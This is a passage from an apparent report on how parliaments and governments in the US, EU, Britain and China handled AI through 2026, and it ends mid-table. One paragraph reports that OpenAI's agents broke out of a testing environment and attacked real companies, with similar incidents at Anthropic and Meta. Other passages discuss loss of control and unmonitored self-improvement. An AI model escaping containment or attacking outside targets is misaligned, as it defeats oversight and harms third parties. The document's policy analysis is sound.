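Even with a large majority, Democrats could not pass most laws without Republican votes. With 54 to 56 seats in the Senate, they would need four to six Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if they won 261 House seats, Hashim's highest estimate, they would need 29 Republicans there and at least 11 in the Senate.

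A safety law therefore depends on Trump's support or on a sizeable Republican revolt. Hashim thinks both are possible, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who tied him to the industry, and because AI companies have begun to soften their opposition to regulation. But Trump's first moves after the election made his support look less likely. Besides his post in favour of "Super Intelligence", he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad. He did sign the Affordability and Jobs Act, but that law also made energy projects easier to build, which he wanted. A safety law would similarly need to include something he wants, or be part of a budget or defence bill that he could not easily veto.

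Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want to license developers, while others prefer bank-style federal charters, lawsuits or taxes. The party could hold dozens of hearings without settling this. Earlier in 2026, Democrats found it easier to agree on what to oppose. Hashim reported in June, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that House Democrats were likely to fight Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, partly to avoid giving Republicans a success before the midterms. Republicans will have the same reason to withhold their votes before the 2028 elections.

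Congress also has other work to do. Akin expects the new senators from Republican-leaning states to press for early results on affordability. About six in ten Democratic voters want investigations of the Trump administration to be among the highest priorities. The Senate also has to vote on the president's nominees, and the war with Iran may still need attention. Committees can hold hearings on AI meanwhile, but a safety law would compete for floor time with bills on the cost of living, which twice as many voters call a high priority.

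National Law Review's forecast is more cautious than Hashim's and fits these obstacles better. The publication predicts oversight first, then narrower laws on issues such as children's safety and chip exports, which already have bipartisan support. A comprehensive law may not pass until after a major AI incident. Newton fears a repeat of what happened with social media after the 2016 election, when Congress debated for years without passing meaningful regulation and left judges and juries to deal with the companies. AI is developing much faster than social media did, so a delay of the same length would leave Congress further behind.

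## Parliaments and governments outside the United States

Legislatures outside the United States also give AI a small share of their time. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Japan and Brazil. By its broadest count, AI came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

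### What members of 33 parliaments said

To study how parties talk about AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg first searched official records for words connected with AI, automation and algorithms, in each country's own languages. They kept the search wide to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. The search returned 19,411 speeches.

The researchers then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify whether each speech linked AI to jobs, wages, skills or working conditions, and 5,317 did. For these, the model also recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker wanted. The researchers did not tell the model each speaker's party family.

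To check the model, a person also coded 538 speeches, and agreed with the model on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Agreement fell to 85.8% on another 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult. The model is accurate enough for comparing broad categories, though less so for rare ones.

The rise from 1.06% to 1.70% comes from the wide search, so it includes speeches that mentioned AI only in passing. The share of these speeches that linked AI to work rose faster, from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two figures shows how much parliamentary speech concerned AI and work:

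- 2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%, or about one speech in 520
- Early 2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%, or about one speech in 175

AI's share of debates in the full chamber tripled in three years but was still small. The figures exclude committees, where much of the detailed work on laws takes place. They also end in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so they don't cover the alarm that followed.

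Most speakers who proposed a response to AI's effects on work wanted more AI. Enablement and investment, such as help for companies adopting AI or money for infrastructure, made up 55.2% of the responses. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a shorter working week, 2.3%. The calls for regulation were often about issues outside the workplace, and the largest group, at 36.1%, concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative workers.

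Earlier research on automation usually assumed that political conflict begins when workers lose out, which would lead to more talk of compensation. Chueri and Törnberg expected regulation and investment to be more prominent than compensation, because AI's effects on jobs were still unsettled. They suggest that too few workers may have lost out to AI so far to make compensation a prominent issue. If so, it should come up more often once layoffs become visible.

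Parties disagreed more about what AI would do than about whether to discuss it. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. The radical right's optimism is surprising because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Their speakers talked about national strength and the danger of falling behind, much as mainstream conservatives did.

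Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to discuss AI and work, to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment. Opposition parties were more likely to call AI a threat and to favour regulation. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the differences between left and right. The study compared parties in and out of government without isolating the effect of entering it, so it doesn't prove that taking office changes a party's views.

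### Why parties saw little to gain

Voters were already worried about AI and jobs while parties were saying little about either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politicians could turn that worry into support, using a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One read nothing, and the others each read a statement by an invented politician about automation and AI:

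- **Optimistic:** productivity will rise and new jobs will appear, so government should promote the technology.
- **Pessimistic:** jobs will disappear and working conditions will worsen, so government should protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain, so government should do both.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements.

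| Statement people read | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect. A politician who warned that AI would destroy jobs could persuade more people that government should act, but could not expect more people to take action themselves.

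The statements also did not divide people into opposing camps. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention mainly among pessimists, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. As Battiston and colleagues point out, this makes AI a poor issue for populist parties, which look for subjects that divide voters. Other parties also have a reason to wait, because it is uncertain who will win and lose from AI.

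When asked, about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so they cannot say whether any statement affected whether people signed. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

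The experiment helps explain why parties kept quiet in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about 2026. People read one text about jobs from a politician with no party, at a time when few had used an AI agent. The American Democrats who later campaigned against data centres gave voters a specific building or bill to oppose, which none of the three statements did.

### The European Union: a law delayed before it took full effect

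Governments can also act without waiting for AI to become a campaign issue, as the European Union did with its AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it became law in August 2024. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Most of these requirements were due to start on August 2, 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said "This is not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She said companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. The EU gave final approval on June 29, 2026, five weeks before the old deadline (Pala 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk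 obligations*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into products such as lifts and toys have until August 2, 2028.

The missing standards were a real problem. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the delay inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. The EU had put great effort into passing the law but had not finished implementing it.

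Unfinished standards explain only part of the package. It also reduced paperwork for companies with up to 750 employees, and its stated goal was to make Europe more competitive while still protecting citizens. It was called "Omnibus VII", one of a series meant to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules, and the US government had also raised concerns. AI had stayed on the agenda rather than losing its place to a war or an election, but it was getting attention as part of Europe's worries about its economy, which made safety rules look like a burden.

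Businesses did not get everything they wanted. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators restored a duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules. They also gave companies three months instead of six to introduce transparency measures for AI-generated content. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time. Her criticism is fair, because delaying a requirement does not make it easier to meet.

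Public concern seems to have had little influence on either the original proposal or the delay. The Commission wrote the proposal before most people had used a chatbot, and companies and governments pressed for the delay. But the package that postponed some of the AI Act's more technical parts also added a popular ban, effective December 2026, on AI tools that make nude images of real people without their consent. The ban followed public outrage at the start of that year over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

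By September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Ireland, had backed a Finland-led declaration that AI should remain under human control and that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* notes that the United States and China, where companies build most of these models, did not support it. Britain did not sign it either.

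### Britain: an institute without a law

Britain started testing AI early but was late to legislate. The AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley summit that November. He later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

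The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill". The King's Speech, in which the government sets out its plans for legislation, came a few days after the summit and did not include one. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, warned in *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* that this was the last chance to pass a significant law before the election. An institute needed money and staff, which Sunak could provide without taking up Parliament's time.

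The Labour Party then won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers repeatedly put it off:

- **July 2024:** the first Labour King's Speech contained one line about "appropriate legislation". People expected a draft bill by the end of the year, but none appeared.
- **November 2024:** the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would bring in the law within the next year.
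- **Autumn 2025:** the government was expected to begin a consultation. By March 2026 it had not, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.
- **May 2026:** the next King's Speech had no AI bill either. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists other measures that did get in, including a levy on overnight visitors and a draft ban on ticket touting.

*Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that anonymous Labour sources said ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. In LabourList, the opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities". The minister for AI said that the institute needed no legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's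 prime concern* (Hersey, 2026).

The government had also come to see AI mainly as a source of growth. The cabinet agreed its commitment to AI in November 2024, long before announcing it, according to New Statesman (2026). Ministers were then discovering how little money they had. In January 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, introduced the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report with promises of higher productivity and better public services. Labour had moved from promising rules in opposition to promoting adoption in office, as Chueri and Törnberg's comparison of parties would suggest. Trump's return to the White House in the same period may also have contributed, and the public record doesn't show which reason mattered most.

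Voters had not asked for the delay. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported creating an AI regulator and 96% wanted audits of powerful systems. But these were answers to prompted questions, and they did not make the government fear losing votes over AI.

### How AI reached the British prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on July 20, 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists his priorities as the cost of living, moving power out of London and paying for social care. He abolished the technology department that Sunak had created. But he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What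 can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, later wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him that July.

Several events changed this within four months. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. On September 9, members of the Commons questioned Burnham about the warning. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that they also asked about a claim that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

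The claim drew attention to the weakness of an institute that has no law behind it. Developers work with the institute voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, so it cannot require them to show it a model. By October the institute again had access to major American models before release.

Burnham's first response was diplomatic. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI at the United Nations in September. Hours earlier Trump had told the same meeting that the United States rejected any global scheme of control. Britain may have declined to sign the Finnish declaration to keep Trump willing to talk. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, suspected that the government wanted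 to stay close to Washington because the institute depends on access to American models.

At home the government moved more cautiously. It refused to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, but was "exploring" narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that the announcement contained no new powers, timetable or obligations on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

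The same month, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. American senators had used a similar shortcut when they put their data centre rules into a permitting bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the British clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause could matter more than any of Narayan's promises, but because it is so broad, much would depend on how ministers used it.

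In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. On November 30, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI tools had helped the attackers, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He also cited a letter in which the institute warned that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

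Burnham was now spending his own time on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. In the second half of November, Downing Street also announced a trade deal with the European Union and long-range drones for Ukraine, so the government was still dividing its attention among AI, the economy and a war.

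The British public had not made AI a top priority. In an Ipsos poll that month, 37% named inflation as an important issue, 37% immigration and 31% the economy. Fakti's *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK* does not mention AI among the main concerns. Burnham told the United Nations that he knew how worried people were, but warnings from his own specialists and an attack on a government department seem to have influenced him more. The institute could give that warning because Britain had kept funding it for three years under three prime ministers. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

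The UK still had no general AI law. In November another Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, with a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training or block a model's release. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security bill*, a report from the Society for Computers & Law, lists ten gaps that the committee found, including the lack of any legal right to examine models. Burnham's November 30 announcement did not promise such a bill.

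### China: priorities from the top

China is not among the 33 countries in Chueri and Törnberg's study, and speeches in its legislature would be a poor guide to its government's priorities. The Communist Party's leaders set those in private, then publish plans that ministries, provinces and state-owned companies have to follow. AI was already a priority more than five years before ChatGPT was released. In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

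In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials. He called for self-reliance in chips and software and warned that AI brought unprecedented risks. That August the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October the party's Central Committee included AI Plus in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

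China has also regulated quickly where its leaders saw a threat to political control. Officials published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final rules, which took effect that August, require providers of public chatbots to keep out content that could undermine the state. Further rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

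China, like Britain, has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In the meantime, China added a short article on AI to its cybersecurity law, which supports research and calls for closer monitoring of risks.

China's leaders had to divide their attention among a property slump, weak consumer spending, youth unemployment and a trade conflict with the United States. These problems probably strengthened their interest in AI, which could bring growth and reduce dependence on American technology. The problems also gave the government less reason to slow the industry down. European and British leaders had also turned to AI for growth when their economies were weak, but China's leaders did not have to win over a parliament first.

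China's political system can quickly turn a leader's interest into money and staff, but it works badly when officials punish people for reporting a problem, as they did in Wuhan in early 2020. An engineer who sees a dangerous failure in a model that the leadership wants to succeed could face similar pressure. Outsiders also know little about what the Politburo discusses, so China's published plans are better evidence of its official priorities than of how its leaders spend their time.

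Public opinion has put little pressure on Beijing to restrict AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country, and some respondents may have been guarded, but the gap is very large. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, though they still watch for public anger. They abandoned their strict Covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities. The controls were also failing to stop the virus and hurting the economy. AI has not provoked protests on that scale.

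## Predictions of how governments would respond, tested against the cases

Between 2024 and 2026, people working on AI policy published very different forecasts of how governments would behave as AI improved. Some expected the state to take over the most advanced projects, some expected voters to demand action, and others doubted that more attention would help. Several forecasts have deadlines in 2027 or 2028, so the cases can only partly test them.

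### A government project by 2028

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, would decide wars, so the government would never leave it to a start-up. He also thought that only a government could keep Chinese spies from stealing the models, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow when the facts might change every week.

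Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, that the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. This need not mean nationalisation, since the companies could work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

He expected the government to respond late and clumsily, as it did to Covid in early 2020, when Congress went from paying little attention to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. His other precedent was the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

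Aschenbrenner was right about what would alarm officials. He named the hacking of critical systems and Chinese infiltration of AI companies as likely triggers, and fears of both kinds motivated the export controls of June 2026. The government also cooperated more with the companies. Around the end of September, the White House hosted technology leaders who signed a "morally binding" accord on AI safety, which allowed the companies to agree on common standards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #188*. In early December, three US cyber and intelligence offices issued a joint statement on advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that eight large companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers.

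None of this amounted to a government project, because the companies had not merged and Congress had not paid for their computers. Private investors were already supplying enormous sums, so the state had one less reason to step in. The administration also spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, one of the companies that any national project would need.

The comparison with Covid is weaker than it looks, because Congress spent trillions when hospitals were already filling and businesses had closed. AI has produced alarming test results and some real attacks, but nothing on that scale. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has two years to run, and a disaster or a war could quickly make it come true.

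### The leading issue of the 2028 election

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the pressure to come from voters. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, published in the spring of 2026, he predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He acknowledged that it had played no part in the 2024 election and did not appear in Gallup's latest list of voters' concerns. But he argued that AI was already unpopular, with 26% of voters feeling positive about it and 46% negative, and that its effects would soon become personal as people lost jobs, faced AI-assisted attacks and learned that their government could use AI to analyse data it had bought about them from brokers.

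The November 2026 midterms support part of this prediction. Many voters called AI important when pollsters asked about it by name, but almost nobody mentioned it in answer to an open question. To become voters' top issue in 2028, AI would have to overtake prices, which affect nearly everyone every week.

Job losses are the most plausible way for that to happen. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht argues that even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if companies stopped hiring junior office workers. But a laid-off accountant may tell a pollster that the main problem is "jobs" rather than AI. So McGuire could be right about what moves voters even if polls still rank the economy first.

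Politicians may also decline to lead on the issue, as the 2024 experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggested, although some candidates have since won races by campaigning against data centres.

McGuire also warned that the longer politicians waited, the more likely they were to respond hastily to a crisis. Anthropic's Fable 5 model went off the market within hours in June 2026. That was hasty, but voters played no part in it. The permitting law passed nine weeks after its introduction and was a response to voters, but its charges on data centres came from proposals that members of Congress had been working on since at least the summer.

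### Attention that depends on other grievances

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht accepts that AI will attract attention but doubts that good policy will follow. Leicht first argues that AI's effects are hard to trace. When AI speeds up drug discovery, the drugs reach patients years later with nothing to show that AI helped, while layoffs are easy to see. Leicht predicts that once AI is a major issue, people will blame it for unemployment, whatever its cause.

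Politicians will attach AI to whatever they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders made it part of his case against corporate power, and Josh Hawley made it part of his case against large technology companies. How long they keep talking about AI depends on whether it helps their main message and on how voters feel about the economy. Support for an AI policy can therefore rise or fall with inflation, whatever the policy's merits. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, likewise expects AI to activate existing political divisions and become a partisan issue, as trade and immigration did.

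Leicht's advice depends on how much precision a policy needs. He argues that large-scale redistribution after job losses will never pass without public pressure, so advocates should prepare for that pressure and give politicians workable ideas early. For example, he suggests persuading populists that higher general corporate taxes would be as popular as a special tax on AI use, and better policy. But a slightly wrong version of frontier safety rules or an international treaty could do more harm than good, so he wants experts from industry and the safety movement to settle those quietly. He also suggests that both sides use their political spending to steer politicians towards other subjects.

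This proposal has an obvious democratic problem, which Leicht admits "keeps me up, too". He answers that voters elect representatives to attempt solutions and can judge the results afterwards. But when Americans voted in November 2026, they could not judge the White House's framework for testing frontier models, because the framework, which officials had settled with companies that summer, was still secret.

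Advocates of regulation object on strategic grounds that companies will spend heavily against any rules unless the public forces them to give way. Leicht considers this fear rational and tells companies to remove it by compromising, since refusal invites harsher rules later. Trippenbach and colleagues assume the opposite, that politicians in democracies respond to public demand, at least in the constituencies that matter most to them. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) offers evidence that open argument can work. In little more than a year, Alfour's campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. However, politicians risk little by adding their names to a campaign, and Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

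Leicht's diagnosis has held up well. Public anger over electricity bills produced a law that treats a frontier model's data centre like any other data centre. The "woke AI" order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic turned questions about AI into tests of political loyalty. He also observed that members of the alliance against the ban on state AI laws agreed little on what should replace it, and they were still divided at the end of the year.

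His remedy has fared worse against the evidence. The studies of American politics found that representatives sided with their donors more often when a disaster distracted the press, and both AI companies and their critics now fund campaigns. Officials prepared the June controls without public debate and still wrote a rule so broad that it covered every foreigner. Rules can also be precise when the public is paying attention. The permitting law has detailed rules on who pays for a transformer because legislators had a proposal ready when voters became angry.

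### Political will and ready proposals

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, thinks the main obstacle is that few people in power believe in the danger. His 2026 post, *The bottleneck is political will not research*, argues that good safety practices exist but governments do not enforce them. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the subject. Segerie acknowledges that he has an interest in this conclusion, because his organisation holds such conversations.

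Segerie's figures for the US Congress show how far belief is from action. Some 40 members, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI by mid-2026. The number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. If that continued, a majority of 268 would have discussed it after about 15 more months:

5.5 × log₂(268 ÷ 40) ≈ 15

But Segerie rated those public discussions at only level 0 or 1 on his scale of how far a policymaker has engaged with the danger. He counted roughly three members at level 3, and pointed to Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders, who had all introduced bills.

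He thinks waiting for a shocking event will not solve this, because an event changes minds only if people already believe that such an event would be a warning, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. In his meetings with ministers' staff, the hacking model Claude Mythos Preview raised concern about cyberattacks but little else, and some officials asked whether it was just hype. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also treats lack of understanding as the main obstacle.

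Whittlestone's approach depends less on changing people's beliefs. Besides making better arguments and preparing for the next rise in interest, she recommends policies that reduce AI risks while serving a goal the government already has. For example, using AI to develop vaccines faster would help against engineered diseases and also appeal to ministers who want growth. She insists that the other benefit be real, because advocates who disguise safety rules as something else would lose trust.

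The cases support the advice to have a proposal ready. Britain had no plan for a lockdown in March 2020, while Taiwan had rewritten its laws after SARS. Google had helped to draft a chatbot bill in Colorado before bereaved parents could get their own ideas into it. *Radical Optionality* applies the same point to staff and expertise, arguing that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI take years to build. The example of Britain's AI Security Institute supports this. The prime minister took its warnings seriously in November 2026 because the government had kept funding it when interest was low.

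Leaders' lack of belief in a risk explains less of their response than Segerie suggests. Trump told a journalist in February 2020 that Covid was deadlier than severe flu, and still played it down. The head of the US environmental agency accepted his experts' ranking of risks but could not move the money, because Congress had assigned it. In September 2026, Trump heard several company leaders ask for slower AI development and rejected the idea. More conversations might not have changed any of these decisions, which also depended on the law and on the downsides leaders expected from acting. Policy windows have also reopened sooner than people who warn of a last chance suggest. Interest in AI safety faded in early 2025 and returned within about 14 months.

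### The case against extraordinary measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute that superintelligence should be a top priority. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposes understanding AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said policymakers should take AI seriously, but that its largest effects would take decades because businesses and institutions have to reorganise around it. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that, if this view is right, drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse.

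In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of their account of the economy but thought AI's dangers called for extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They define an intervention as more extraordinary the more it does three things:

- restricts people because of a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated;
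- puts the burden on people other than those who would cause the harm;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to such measures is that they would not work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the methods for building AI are widely known. Models that anyone can download were only months behind the best ones. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would therefore have to restrict more and more models, and perhaps research as well. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer making society more resilient to attacks from any source, for example by using AI to find flaws in hospital software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

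They concede that American governments are bad at this kind of work. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to pay for it, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. They were right about the temptation to restrict, as the order that took Fable 5 off the market showed the next month. It had all three features: it was aimed at anticipated misuse, it restricted the developer and its ordinary users, and it reached Anthropic as a letter from the commerce secretary.

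Voters make the problem worse. American presidents gained votes for disaster relief but none for preparedness. Resilience, the approach that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, is a form of preparedness, so governments may find it the hardest approach to sustain. But Britain's November 2026 budget funded cyber defences in schools and hospitals, and Mowshowitz lists a new Californian mandate on gene synthesis.

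Critics dispute the premise more than the policies. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that nobody can responsibly dismiss the prospect that AI will soon improve itself and transform the world, since many well-informed people with good forecasting records expect it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the comparison with ordinary tools is deeply wrong, but that Narayanan and Kapoor may have reached the right policies anyway, because slowing down would weaken Western defences while rivals continued.

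In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the AI as Normal Technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same. In September, he wrote in response to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress. People still do the work that nobody can specify in advance, he argued, and scientific progress can slow even as each researcher produces more.

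He nevertheless called research without human involvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. A writer who works at OpenAI takes a similar position in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, supporting laws that keep people in control of AI development but opposing broad limits on using AI to improve AI. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several people who expect superintelligence soon also agreed that unmonitored self-improvement should not happen. A narrow rule on this subject might therefore win support from people who otherwise disagree about AI.

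### When many decisions arrive at once

Even a government that made AI its first priority could fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. They also estimate that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers, so they think such a decade is more likely than not once AI can match people at research.

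If AI advances quickly, governments would have to decide within a few years how to handle new weapons, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. To show how hard this would be, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People still think and parliaments still work at their normal speed, so it is as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

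Suppose, for illustration, that technology raises one question a year that needs a major law, and a legislature can settle two, so no question has to wait. If technology moves ten times as fast, ten questions arrive each year. Eight are still waiting after the first year and 40 after the fifth. Declaring AI a priority would help only if it raised the number of questions the legislature could settle, because by then AI issues would be competing mainly with one another for the legislature's time.

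Something like this had already begun on a small scale in 2026, when data centres, chatbots, state laws and frontier models all competed for Congress's time. Agencies can handle some of the work, as they did with the December warning on encryption. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove obstacles to their own use of AI, and to design institutions for new subjects before those subjects become urgent. They accept that good AI advisers could help with many later decisions, but not with those governments face before such advisers exist.

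### How far AI moves while a law passes

The formula used for the effect of delay in the pandemic, 2^(t/d), also gives how much AI capabilities can grow while a bill is in progress, where *t* is the time the bill takes and *d* is the time capabilities take to double.

McGuire cites two studies which found that capabilities had doubled about every four months since 2024. His forecast for the 2028 election follows from this rate, since eight doublings in 32 months would be a 256-fold increase, close to his figure of 250. Hyperdimensional reports a more recent finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Combined with the four-month figure, this suggests a doubling time of about two months.

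There is no good figure for how long a typical law takes, partly because most bills never pass. The table uses three real periods and an assumed year.

| Time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
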